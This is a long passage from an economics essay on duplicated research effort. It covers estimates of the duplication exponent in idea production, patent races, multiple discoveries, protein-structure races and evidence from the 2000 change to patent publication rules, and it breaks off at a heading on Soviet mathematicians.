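| 0.5 | 11.1% | 1.67 times |
| 0.75 | 14.4% | 2.17 times |
| 1 | 17.0% | 2.55 times |

A low λ reduces the best amount of research less than proportionally, because Jones and Williams also require the model to fit past growth. To fit that growth, a lower λ requires a lower difficulty exponent β, which means that today's research helps future researchers more.

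Jones and Williams conclude that an economy without research taxes or subsidies typically does too little research. The exceptions require an "extremely strong" stepping-on-toes effect and a "very high" interest rate. The interest rate matters because much of the benefit that firms neglect comes in the future. The result holds under many changes to their assumptions. In one test, only a tenth of new designs added anything useful and the rest replaced existing products, but firms still spent too little on research at λ = 0.5 and an interest rate of 7%.

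The phrase "very high" makes their conclusion look somewhat stronger than it is. They took 7% from the average return on the American stock market over a century, and at that ordinary rate firms already spend slightly too much on research when λ is 0.25. Published statistical estimates of λ average only about 0.2. Taken literally, the model would then imply that governments should tax research, which most of them subsidise.

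The case for a tax depends heavily on the interest rate. Putting λ = 0.2 into Jones and Williams's formulas, with the other settings unchanged, gives research spending about a fifth too high at an interest rate of 7%. Spending is close to the best level at about 6%, and less than half of the best level at 4%, the lowest rate they consider.

Jones and Williams also think λ is probably higher. In their framework, λ equals the rate of return that statistical studies find for research, multiplied by research's share of output and divided by productivity growth. They take 30% as a cautious figure for the return and 2.2% as a cautious figure for the share, with productivity growing at 1.25% a year:

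0.30 × 0.022 / 0.0125 ≈ 0.53

Jones and Williams therefore treat about 0.5 as a plausible lower bound for λ. The calculation depends on estimated returns, and they acknowledge that measurement problems can bias such estimates. If the actual return were 12%, λ would be about 0.2.

A low λ may also exaggerate the incentive to do too much research. Jones and Williams assume that all the loss from adding researchers falls on other firms, and only losses that fall on others lead firms to overinvest. A company that moves on to its own weaker projects, or whose staff spend more time in meetings, bears the loss itself and has reason to stop adding researchers before the loss becomes too large. If half the shortfall at λ = 0.2 arose inside firms, the incentive to overinvest would be much weaker than the model implies.

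Underinvestment therefore seems more likely across the economy, though a λ near 0.2 would make it much less certain. An economy can have too little research overall even when too many laboratories are pursuing the same invention. Raising every reward would bring in more researchers, but in Bryan and colleagues' model it would also push them further towards quick, less valuable projects. Bryan and colleagues suggest raising the reward for slower, more valuable work relative to other work, or allowing competitors to form joint research ventures.

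## Statistical estimates of the duplication exponent

Economists estimate λ by comparing countries, companies or years with different numbers of researchers. Their estimates average about 0.2, so doubling the number of researchers makes research only 15% faster. People who build growth models often assume 0.5 to 0.75 instead. Most of the known errors make the estimates too low, so the true value is probably above 0.2, but the data are too poor to establish how far.

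### How a regression estimates λ

Taking logarithms turns the idea production function into a sum:

log(new ideas) = log δ + λ · log L + φ · log A

This section uses φ = 1 − β, as most statistical studies do. A regression finds the values of λ and φ that best fit a set of observations. Suppose two countries start with the same knowledge, but one has twice as many researchers. If it produces 15% more new ideas, that implies a λ of 0.2, while 41% more would imply a λ of 0.5.

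Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists measure new ideas by patents or by growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. They measure L by research spending or by the number of scientists and engineers, and A by past patents or the level of productivity.

The result also depends on whose research the regression covers. A small company in a patent race might double its patents by doubling its research, but some of the extra patents would be for inventions its rivals would have made anyway. The company's data alone would then suggest a λ of 1 even if the industry's total output barely rose. National figures include the losses that a country's companies impose on one another, but not those they impose on companies abroad.

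### Results from patents and productivity

The average of 0.2 comes from *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), a meta-analysis that combines the results of many earlier studies. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals favour some results over others. They usually favour large, statistically clear effects, and in that case an average of published estimates would be too high.

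Estimates of λ tend to be higher when economists measure research effort by labour, include variables for a country's international links, or use population as a proxy for the stock of knowledge. They tend to be lower when population is used as a proxy for research effort. Population is an inaccurate measure of research effort because two countries with equal populations can employ very different numbers of researchers. Random errors in measuring an input pull its estimated effect towards zero.

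Estimates also tend to be higher when economists use an instrumental variable, something that changes the amount of research but affects the output of ideas in no other way. A suitable instrument corrects for random measurement errors and for reverse causation, where good prospects attract researchers and make them look more productive than they are. Correcting for reverse causation alone would normally lower the estimate, so other errors probably lower ordinary estimates by more than reverse causation raises them.

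Samples limited to rich countries give lower estimates, but the reason is unclear. Researchers in rich countries may duplicate each other's work more, or these countries may differ too little in how much research they do for a regression to detect its effect.

Individual studies vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) collected earlier estimates. Pakes and Griliches (1984) and Hall and colleagues (1988) studied patents and research spending at American firms, while *Equilibrium R&D and the patent-R&D ratio* (Kortum, 1993) studied American industrial research. Porter and Stern (2000) compared patents and researcher numbers across the OECD's mostly rich member countries. Gong and colleagues (2004) used data on the United States and Germany, and Abdih and Joutz (2006) looked for long-run relationships between trends.

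| Study | Data | λ | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakes and Griliches | American firms | 0.56 | – |
| Hall and colleagues | American firms | 0.16 to 0.34 | – |
| Kortum | American industry | 0.12 to 0.30 | – |
| Porter and Stern | OECD countries | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.02 to 1.19 |
| Gong and colleagues | United States and Germany | 0.10 to 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.83 |
| Abdih and Joutz | Long-run trends | 0.21 | 1.44 |

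Pakes and Griliches's relatively high estimate comes from a model that lets spending affect patents over several years. A regression that matched patents only with the same year's spending would miss inventions that took longer and would probably underestimate λ.

Porter and Stern's estimates depend heavily on how they treat existing knowledge. In their most direct version, λ was between 0.39 and 0.48 and φ was around 1. When they allowed for knowledge from other countries and for changes in research productivity over time, λ ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 and φ from 0.02 to 0.90. In a version with regional, language and trade links, λ fell to between 0.20 and 0.36.

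Some of the φ values are hard to believe. A φ of 1.44 means that β is −0.44, so even a constant number of researchers would produce faster and faster percentage growth. American productivity growth has been stable or falling, even with many more researchers. Because the number of researchers and the stock of knowledge usually increase together, a regression that overestimates φ, the effect of existing knowledge, also tends to underestimate λ, the effect of adding researchers.

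The average estimates have a milder version of this problem. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018), a companion meta-analysis, puts the average φ below 1 but close to it. Between 1948 and 2014, American research effort grew by about 5.15% a year and productivity by 1.41%. If λ were 0.2 and φ were 0.8, productivity should have been growing about 60% faster by the end of that period than at the start, but its growth did not speed up. Steady growth with λ at 0.2 would require a φ of about 0.27. The mismatch may come partly from units, since a φ that describes past patents need not describe productivity.

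### Why λ and β are hard to tell apart

In long national records, researchers and knowledge rise together so closely that a regression can hardly separate their effects. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, examined the series that Bloom and colleagues had compiled for the American economy. The correlation ρ between researchers and productivity was 0.974, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect proportion. For the purpose of separating the two exponents, this reduces the useful number of observations from n to roughly

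n · (1 − ρ²) = 67 · (1 − 0.974²) ≈ 3

Sixty-seven years of data are therefore worth about as much as three independent observations.

Erdil and colleagues fitted the idea production function to these data and estimated λ at 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8. A conventional 95% range runs from slightly below zero to almost 3, which includes nearly every value anyone has proposed. They estimated β at 5.4, with a standard error of about 2.5. They estimated the ratio of λ to β much more precisely, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, provided that λ is positive.

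A standard test on these data could not rule out a λ of zero, at which the number of researchers would have no effect on progress. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who thinks more researchers drove American productivity growth must believe it for other reasons. Such reasons are easy to find, since inventions come from people who work on them, but they do not help to choose between a λ of 0.2 and a λ of 0.8.

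The high correlation also makes small measurement errors much more harmful. At a correlation of 0.974, only about 5% of the variation in the number of researchers is independent of productivity. If errors made up 2.6% of the total variation, they would account for half of that independent part and halve the estimate of λ.

### What Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb measured

Bloom and colleagues implicitly set the duplication exponent, λ, at 1 instead of estimating it, because they define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. Their measure therefore falls whenever output per researcher falls, whether the cause is crowding among researchers working at the same time or ideas becoming harder to find.

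By their measure, American research effort has increased 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Productivity is growth divided by research effort, so the increase in effort accounts for a factor of 23 in that fall, and slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than 2. If λ were 0.5, a 23-fold increase in researchers would raise effective research effort only 4.8-fold, and productivity per unit of effective effort would have fallen by a factor of about 8.5. If λ were 0.2, it would have fallen by a factor of only 3.3.

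Their finding that ideas are getting harder to find therefore survives at a lower λ, but the effect is much smaller. Jones's values of β for individual technologies, which run from 0.2 for computer chips to around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, also assume that λ is 1. At λ = 0.2, they would all be a fifth as large.

### A chess program with better data

Erdil and colleagues got a more precise estimate from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured its progress between 2013 and 2024 by how much less computation it needed to play equally well, and research effort by the number of tests developers completed each day on a shared platform. The number of tests followed the program's progress much less closely than the number of American researchers follows productivity, so the two exponents were easier to separate.

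The estimate of λ was 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, and the estimate of β was 0.48. Doubling the number of tests would therefore have made progress about 31% faster. This value of λ is well above the published average but still implies a large loss. It applies to experiments run in parallel, not to people, and developers who doubled their tests might not have had twice as many good ideas to test.

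Developers may also run more tests when they have promising changes to try, which would make tests look more useful than they are. If they instead run more tests when progress is difficult, the estimate would be too low. Erdil and colleagues could not find an instrumental variable to settle the question.

Stockfish also shows that a common shortcut can fail. When research effort and output both grow at steady rates, dividing the growth rate of output by that of effort gives the ratio of λ to β. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its tests by 23%, which gives a ratio of 2.4, while the full model gave 0.83. The shortcut overestimated the ratio almost threefold because the program had not settled into steady growth.

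For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress and a count of people publishing papers, which they combined with broad initial assumptions about the exponents. For computer vision, the central estimate of λ was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.29 to 6.0. The ranges for three other fields were at least as wide in proportion, so these figures neither support nor contradict an average of 0.2.

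### Which way the errors push

Several common problems would distort an estimate even with plenty of independent observations. The table gives the estimate that a regression would produce if the true λ were 0.5 and the regression had only one of these problems.

| Problem | Example | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Rising research wages | Spending doubles while wages rise by 20% | 0.37 |
| Random errors in measuring research | Errors make up half of the usable variation in L | 0.25 |
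| Weaker recruits | Three times as many researchers have 1.5 times as much total ability | 0.18 |
| Ideas from abroad | Domestic researchers double in number but had supplied only a tenth of the country's new ideas | 0.06 |
| Hiring when prospects improve | Researchers double in number just as ideas become 20% easier to find | 0.76 |

Research spending can overstate growth in research, because laboratories that all try to expand at once bid up the pay of the scientists already available. Bloom and colleagues correct for this by dividing spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The correction is incomplete if researchers' pay rises faster than that average. This wage effect may also explain why Sequeira and Neves found higher values of the exponent in studies that measured labour directly.

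In the example of weaker recruits, which uses Ekerdt and Wu's figures, a λ of 0.5 per unit of ability would look like a λ of slightly less than 0.2 per person, close to the published average. The calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because it attributes the whole fall in average ability to hiring more researchers. A government planning to train more scientists should include the effect of recruits' lower ability in its estimate of λ, but someone measuring how much equally able researchers get in each other's way should exclude it.

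Ideas from abroad seriously distort comparisons of national productivity. As Jones points out, growth in Luxembourg and Singapore does not come only from what their own researchers invent. If foreign discoveries raise productivity everywhere, differences in the number of domestic researchers will seem to matter little. Regressions that use patents by a country's own inventors are less affected, though those inventors also learn from foreign work.

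Reverse causation usually pushes estimates of λ up, because companies tend to hire researchers when they expect good results. It can also push estimates down if governments or companies add researchers in response to disappointing progress.

Patent counts can bias estimates of λ in either direction. American patenting stayed roughly flat while research employment grew, so simply comparing the two would give a λ close to zero. That estimate would be too low if patentable improvements become harder to find as technology advances, as Kortum suggests, because the flat trend would then reflect β rather than λ. The estimate would be too high if extra researchers mainly add minor patents, since a simple count gives a trivial invention the same weight as a major one. A change in the law that encourages companies to patent more can also raise the estimate if it happens while research is expanding.

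Productivity is not a much more reliable measure of output. Its growth is whatever economic growth remains after economists account for labour and capital, so it depends on how they do the accounting. For China after 1978, Erdil and colleagues cite one set of estimates in which productivity grew by 3.6% a year and another in which it barely grew. Such errors make estimates of λ less precise, and bias them if the errors are larger in countries whose research is growing quickly.

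Deciding which research belongs in L is also hard. The spending series that Bloom and colleagues use for the whole economy includes the cost of making music, books and films. They considered studying the falling price of light, but could not work out how to count all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that contributed to it. For chess programs, L could include only the people who work on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count usually grows much faster than the broad one. If the narrow count rose a hundredfold while the research that mattered rose tenfold, the estimated λ would be half the true value.

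### Why modellers choose higher values

These problems are reasons to use a λ above 0.2 in models, but no single regression has all of them. Studies that count researchers avoid the wage problem, and productivity that came from abroad is not a problem for studies of patents. Adding all the corrections together would therefore overstate λ.

The case for an exponent of 0.5 or more rests largely on other evidence, such as the returns to research spending that Jones and Williams used to derive their lower bound. Even people who start from regressions can choose different values. Besiroglu and colleagues used 0.4 in one illustration and described it as consistent with the studies they had collected, though several of those studies have no estimate that high.

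Some of the gap comes from different definitions of an increase in research. Besiroglu and colleagues use separate exponents for researchers and equipment, because a laboratory that hires more people without buying more equipment will gain less than one that expands both. Suppose that doubling both would raise the pace by 41%, and that equipment accounts for 30% of the combined effect. Doubling only the researchers would then raise the pace by about 27%, giving an apparent λ of 0.35. The difference would be small in most American research, where equipment takes between 3% and 20% of spending. It would be larger in deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, which Besiroglu and colleagues estimate is roughly five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering overall.

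Forecasters who study AI also have a reason to remove the loss from weaker recruits, because copies of one model are equally able. This supports a λ above the average from regressions, but it does not single out 0.5 or 0.75. A forecast may involve a thousandfold increase in researchers, while most of the data come from much smaller differences. In most of the search models described earlier, λ falls as the number of parallel attempts rises, so even an accurate estimate from past research could be too high for an increase that large.

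## How often researchers make the same discovery

λ combines several kinds of loss from adding researchers, so regressions cannot show how much of the loss comes from repeated work. Some researchers have measured repetition directly by counting multiple discoveries, results that two or more people or teams found independently. The measured rates range from about 0.02% of American patents to about 5% of projects in one branch of biology. All these counts miss some repeated work, especially projects that people abandon when a rival publishes.

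### Lists of famous cases

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 multiple discoveries and inventions. Well-known cases include calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). Such cases suggest that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people work on the problem. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Merton (1963) names Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among the many people who reached this idea independently.

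*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a 1961 paper in which Merton proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that the ones made only once need special explanation. Henry Cavendish, for instance, left many results unpublished, and later scientists found them again. On this view, many discoveries have a single discoverer only because everyone else stopped work when they heard the news. This must often be true, but the claim is hard to test because any discovery with one discoverer could be a multiple that publication cut short.

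Lists of multiple discoveries cannot show how common these are, because nobody counted the discoveries left off the lists. Some entries may also group together different discoveries. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) discusses the criticism that certain listed cases fit the definition poorly. The light bulb is an example. Joseph Swan's early lamps used a thick carbon rod that needed a large current, while Thomas Edison's thin filament needed much less, which made it practical to light many homes from one power station.

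### Apples and blindfolded pickers

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price tried in 1963 to explain the counts by chance. Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. This is the random choice of projects described earlier, with as many researchers as projects. The number of hands on each apple then closely follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k hands is

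P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!

Here m is the average number of hands per apple, which is 1 in Price's example. About 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one, and 264 get two or more. Merton had by chance also collected 264 multiples, so the two sets of numbers are easy to compare:

| Independent discoverers | Merton's list | Poisson distribution with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
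| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The psychologist Dean Simonton later fitted Poisson distributions to other lists, and argued that chance could explain the pattern without a "spirit of the age" that made particular discoveries ripe. But Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found that discoveries made independently by many researchers were more common than a Poisson distribution predicts. This was true in Merton's list, in a list of 1,434 cases that they credit to Simonton, and in 880 cases from a database of protein structures.

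The Poisson model has a bigger problem with discoveries that only one person made. If m were 1, about 42% of all discoveries would be multiples, but most direct measurements give a few percent at most. An m low enough to make 3% of discoveries multiples would produce about four triple discoveries for every 179 double ones, and Merton counted 51. No single value of m fits both the low share of multiples and the high number of triples. The two are easier to reconcile if most problems attract one team and a few attract many, or if people who compile lists notice the crowded cases more.

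Li and colleagues also compiled their own list by computer, counting papers as multiples if later work cited them in place of the same older paper. They conclude that breakthroughs are usually multiples, but this test does not show that the papers were independent. One of their examples pairs Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA with Franklin and Gosling's, although Watson and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray results.

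### Surveys, patents and paired papers

Surveying scientists avoids relying on famous cases. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, and he published the results in 1974. Clancy reports in *How common is independent discovery?* that 63% said another scientist had anticipated their results at least once, 16% said it had happened more than once, and 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their current projects, the risk is about 2.5% per project.

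At that rate, a scientist would need about 39 projects to have a 63% chance of being beaten at least once. Some of Hagstrom's respondents had probably done that many, but others may have remembered a similar paper as having the same result. Respondents also could not report rivals they had never heard of, including any who gave up.

Patent records give a much lower rate. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first inventor instead of the first applicant. If two groups applied to patent the same invention, the patent office could open a case called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from the years when the disputes probably began, which gives a rate of 0.02%.

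Interferences leave out inventors who never applied because a rival had already done so, and applications that examiners rejected as not new. Clancy also looked at those rejections and found that examiners later used about 14% of a sample of 1.4 million patents to reject someone else's application. Many applicants can get past such a rejection by narrowing their claims, so Clancy estimates that at most about 8% of patents had a close reinvention within a decade. This is 400 times the interference rate, but it includes later work as well as simultaneous work, and some of the applicants may have adapted an invention they already knew about.

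Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, used citations to find pairs of scientific papers that report the same discovery. When scientists repeatedly cite two papers inside the same brackets, they are probably crediting both with one result. Bikard found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. The two papers in a pair tend to have similar wording and publication dates, and journals often printed them back to back.

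Even if no paper appeared in more than one pair, the paired papers would make up less than 0.1% of PubMed. But Bikard's method can only detect a pair if each paper has at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available. It also misses discoveries where one paper got nearly all the credit or the second team never published. The pairs are therefore much better for studying what happens after a simultaneous discovery than for estimating how often one occurs. Bikard acknowledges in an article for INSEAD Knowledge that some pairs match more closely than others.

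Checking candidates by hand can remove many false matches. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) used the citation network to search for physics papers from the same year that had the most similar influence on later work. They then read the 80 candidates with more than 300 citations. Thirty-four were independent discoveries, 30 were the same authors spreading one finding over several papers, and 16 were neither.

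Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, adapted this method to 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Huang found 162 candidate pairs, but only four were on the same topic. Simultaneous discovery may be rarer in AI than in physics, but the comparison is weak because Huang used only citations between ICLR papers and could not match 23% of the papers to citation records. Most of the unmatched papers were rejected and never posted elsewhere, and they probably include some of the repeated work. The data also exclude work that AI companies keep secret.

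### Races to publish a protein's structure

The best measurements come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Two teams working on the same protein are looking for the same answer, whereas two economists studying the minimum wage may use such different data and methods that neither paper replaces the other. Journals require teams to deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank before publication. Deposits stay confidential until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If a team never publishes, the database releases its deposit after a year, so the record includes unpublished projects that would be invisible in other fields.

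Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to find races, in which a second team deposited the same or a very similar protein before the first team's deposit became public. Neither team could therefore have copied the other's structure from the database. Between 1999 and 2017, they found 1,611 races involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%.

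In one race, two teams worked out how an enzyme called cytochrome P450cam binds to a partner protein. The team at the University of California, Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, and the team at Leiden University deposited a nearly identical one a week later. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the less prestigious *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

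On average, losing teams received 21% fewer citations than winners and were nearly 20% less likely to publish in one of the top ten journals. They still received 44% of the citations that the two papers earned together. Most of the penalty came from publishing in a less prominent journal, since papers in the same journal differed by only about 4%. The patent-race models described earlier give the whole prize to the winner, which exaggerates the incentive to race in this field. However, scientists may respond to what they expect to lose, and Hill and Stein found that 822 structural biologists were far too pessimistic:

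| | Scientists' average estimate | Protein Data Bank records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after they submit | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

The 5% figure covers only races in which both teams finished, so it leaves out teams that gave up before depositing anything after learning of a rival's result. Teams usually deposit a structure one to two years after collecting their data. Suppose that gap is 18 months, that deposits by rival teams are spread evenly over the same length of time, and that the first deposit stays confidential for four months. Hill and Stein's definition would then cover only 22% of overlapping projects, and the true share of projects with a rival could also be about 22%, rather than 5%. The share may differ in other fields, particularly those where questions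 have less definite answers.

### What these rates imply for λ

Hill and Stein's figures imply that about 2.5% of projects finished second or later. This is not 1 − λ, because λ depends, as in the search models, on how that share changes when the number of researchers grows. Suppose every repeated project is worthless and all the others are equally valuable. If the number of researchers doubles and repeats rise to 5% of projects, useful output rises by a factor of

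2 × 0.95 / 0.975 ≈ 1.95

which gives a λ of 0.96. Repeats would have to rise from 23% to 45% of all projects to bring λ down to 0.5, and from 30% to 60% to bring it down to 0.2.

Correcting for unfinished races does not close this gap. If overlap is really four or five times as common as the records show, about 11% of projects are repeats. Doubling that share would give a λ of about 0.8. Duplicated results therefore probably explain only a small part of the average regression estimate of 0.2. Unless far more repeated work goes unseen, the rest must come from other kinds of loss or from errors in the regressions.

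Counting projects understates the loss in one way, because researchers crowd onto the most valuable problems. Clancy notes that in an earlier version of Hill and Stein's study, papers on proteins that teams had raced to study received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Weighting by citations would raise the share of work involved in races from 5% to about 7.5%, which is still much too small to produce a λ of 0.5.

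### What a second discovery is worth

The calculation above also treats every repeat as worthless, although a second attempt insures against the first one failing. Merton points out that historians see the people who solved a problem but usually not those who tried and failed, so they cannot tell how many attempts it took to make success likely. A funding agency that paid for only one attempt at each problem would get fewer multiple discoveries, but might also get fewer discoveries overall.

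Low rates of repetition make this insurance more valuable, because they suggest that most discoveries have no backup. Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will do so within 20 years. At 10% a year, which may be more accurate for ideas that everyone recognises as important, the chance falls to 12%. These figures assume that the yearly rate stays constant, and nobody knows whether it does, but they cast doubt on Merton's view that nearly every discovery would soon have been made anyway.

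A repeat discovery can also bring attention to a result that other scientists overlooked. Gregor Mendel published the basic laws of heredity in 1866, but they had little influence until other botanists reached similar results in 1900. A second team may also confirm the first team's result with a different method. In the cytochrome race, the Leiden team used nuclear magnetic resonance as well as X-ray crystallography, and found the two proteins in essentially the same position as Irvine had.

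Teams that are beaten to publication before they finish can do more than confirm the winner's result. Among teams whose rival published first, Hill and Stein compared those that had collected data but not yet deposited a structure with those that had already deposited one. The unfinished teams took 1.4 years longer to get from data to deposit. They tended to add further structures, write more about what the protein does, and use the winner's structure to help solve their own.

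## What changed when disclosure rules or researcher numbers changed

Counts of multiple discoveries show how often researchers repeat each other's work, but not whether they would stop if they knew about it. Natural experiments offer better evidence on that question than comparisons between open and secretive fields, which differ in many other ways. In a natural experiment, an outside event such as a new law changes conditions for some researchers and not others, for reasons that have little to do with how well their research is going. For example, new rules have changed how soon inventors can read about each other's work, and the collapse of the Soviet Union suddenly brought more mathematicians to the United States.

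### Publishing patent applications sooner

Until 2000, the American patent office published an application only if it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act required it to publish most applications after 18 months, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Congress hoped to stop American companies from repeating research that foreign competitors had already done. Applicants could still choose secrecy if they did not seek patents abroad.

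Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, tested whether the law had this effect. They counted how often examiners used a patent to reject part of a later application as obvious or not new, which suggests that the later inventor had repeated earlier work. Their main comparison covers 17,382 patents that inventors sought only in the United States, all filed within a month of the change. Patents from just after the change should resemble those from just before in almost everything except how soon other people could read them. Lück and colleagues also made two other comparisons:

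| Comparison | Fall in rejections by American examiners | Fall in rejections by European examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed just after the change and just before | 10–13% | 5–10% |
| American patents and European patents on the same inventions | – | 7% |
| Patents sought only in the United States and patents also sought abroad | about 4% | 3–4% |

The last comparison gives the smallest falls because patents also sought abroad led to fewer rejections after 2000 too, so it measures only the additional effect on patents not sought abroad. Patents whose owners chose secrecy showed no clear change, which is consistent with publication causing the fall. A few companies rushed to file under the old rule. Nintendo filed 33 applications in the two months around the rule's last day, 29 of them on that day, but leaving that day out did not change the results.

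The American figures are hard to interpret because the data on rejections begin only in March 2008. By then, most of these patents would have been public for years even under the old rule, so the figures probably reflect later reinvention more than simultaneous work. The European records avoid this problem because they go back to 1977, but their counts could have fallen even if duplication did not. Since the change, most inventions appear in two American documents, the published application and the patent, and a citation to the application doesn't count toward the patent's total. Lück and colleagues point out that rejections also fell as a share of all European citations to these patents, by 2.7 to 5.0 percentage points. This answers the objection only if examiners switched to citing the application equally often for every kind of citation.

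The drop in rejections may also overstate the fall in repeated research, because a company that reads a rival's application may leave a claim out of its own after its engineers have already done the work. Even if the whole drop in rejections came from research that companies avoided, λ would hardly change. In the earlier example, where repeats rise from 11% to 22% of projects, removing a tenth of the repeats at both staffing levels raises λ only from 0.81 to 0.83.

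Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, looked for duplication differently, by comparing 316,563 American patents filed between 1998 and 2003 with European "twins" covering the same inventions. The European Patent Office already published applications after 18 months, so the twins show what would probably have happened without the law. The researchers estimate that the law brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half.

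Hegde and colleagues measured overlap by comparing each patent's technology categories with those of patents that other organisations filed in the same field 19 to 36 months later. If inventors use publications to avoid each other's work, the most similar patents should become less similar. Overlap fell by 2.1% at the 95th percentile of similarity. It rose by 12% at the median, probably because inventors borrowed more from related work that didn't compete directly with their own.

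The fall in similarity among the closest patents is weak evidence that duplication decreased, because it appears when Hegde and colleagues compare the patents' categories but not when they compare the text. They attribute this difference to the difficulty of converting long documents into numbers, but the text describes an invention in much more detail than its categories do.

### Building on other people's inventions

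Earlier publication had a clearer effect on follow-on work. Compared with European patents on the same inventions, American patents received 14.7% more citations in the ten years after disclosure. The wait for their first few citations also fell by 25% to 29%, though part of that drop is automatic, since other inventors cannot cite an application while it is secret. Hegde and Luo (2018), in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, found that after the law, biomedical companies licensed inventions about ten months sooner.

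The main weakness of the twin comparison is that American inventors could already read about these inventions in European records. The estimates therefore capture only the effect of publishing them again in the United States, and are probably too low. When the analysis allows for different national trends, the wait for a first citation fell by 20% relative to European twins and by 37% relative to Japanese twins, whose records few Americans could read. Citations barely changed for inventions already in an easily searched international collection. Publication seems to help most when people would otherwise struggle to find the work.

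Companies spent more on research, not less, when the law made their patents public earlier. Hegde and colleagues compared listed American companies according to how long patents in their fields had previously stayed secret. Companies whose patents the law made public about 16 months earlier than others' increased their research spending by about 4% more. This comparison is less convincing than the one between twins because the law affected technology companies more than many others, and their industry went through a boom and a crash in the same years. Patents on digital communications had taken about 48 months to appear, compared with 19 months for those on artificial flowers and wigs. Research spending at the most and least affected companies had followed similar trends before the law, but the companies may still have reacted differently to the crash.

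The opposite happened during the Second World War, when the American government imposed secrecy. From 1940 the patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret, and it lifted nearly all the remaining orders in November 1945. Secrecy could therefore last five years for an invention from 1940 but only a few months for one from 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) identified 6,353 patents that came from these applications and compared them with other patents of the same type and year.

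Relative to those other patents, secret patents from 1945 by inventors without government research contracts were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than such inventors' secret patents from 1940. The missing citations would mostly have come from patents filed three or four years later, so Gross describes a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions. Contractors' patents showed no such effect, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with reliable partners. Companies that received many secrecy orders in a field also became more likely to stop patenting there, at least until 1960.

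Officials chose unusually important inventions to keep secret, which would distort the comparison if they became more selective during the war. Gross found no sign that they did. Citation records begin only in 1947, so they miss some early follow-on work. The study also measures how often inventors built on secret work, but not how often they unknowingly repeated it.

In the idea production function, secrecy affects follow-on work through the stock of knowledge, A, because researchers cannot build on what they have never seen. Ending secrecy could therefore speed up progress considerably even if λ barely changed.

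### Learning from a rival's failure

Inventors learn from others' patents mainly about work that succeeded. Researchers could also avoid wasted effort by learning about failures. Drug companies often hear about these because news of a failed clinical trial usually becomes public quickly. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied drug projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works. The study compared projects whose rivals had just failed with projects at a similar stage without such news.

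| The rival's failed project | Rate at which companies then dropped their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease market, same technology | More than doubled |
| Different disease market, same technology | Rose by 18% |
| Same disease market, different technology | No clear change on average |

When a rival failed, companies responded mainly to what they learned about the technology, even though reduced competition gave them a reason to continue. Krieger estimates that without such learning, companies would have run trials for another 1,683 project-quarters (each is three months of one project), or 3.7% more, at a cost of over $2 billion.

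Similar drugs may also fail for the same reason at about the same time, even if neither company learns from the other. The estimate would then count as saved some projects that were about to end anyway. Krieger tested for this by focusing on projects less likely to have failed on their own, and concluded that shared failures did not explain the results.

Seeing rivals' results can also attract companies to the same technology. Krieger found signs that companies were more willing to test risky drugs when more rivals were using the same approach, since they could learn from each rival's trial without running it themselves. Openness may therefore lead to more parallel attempts at first but help companies abandon the bad ones sooner.

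### Soviet mathematicians in America

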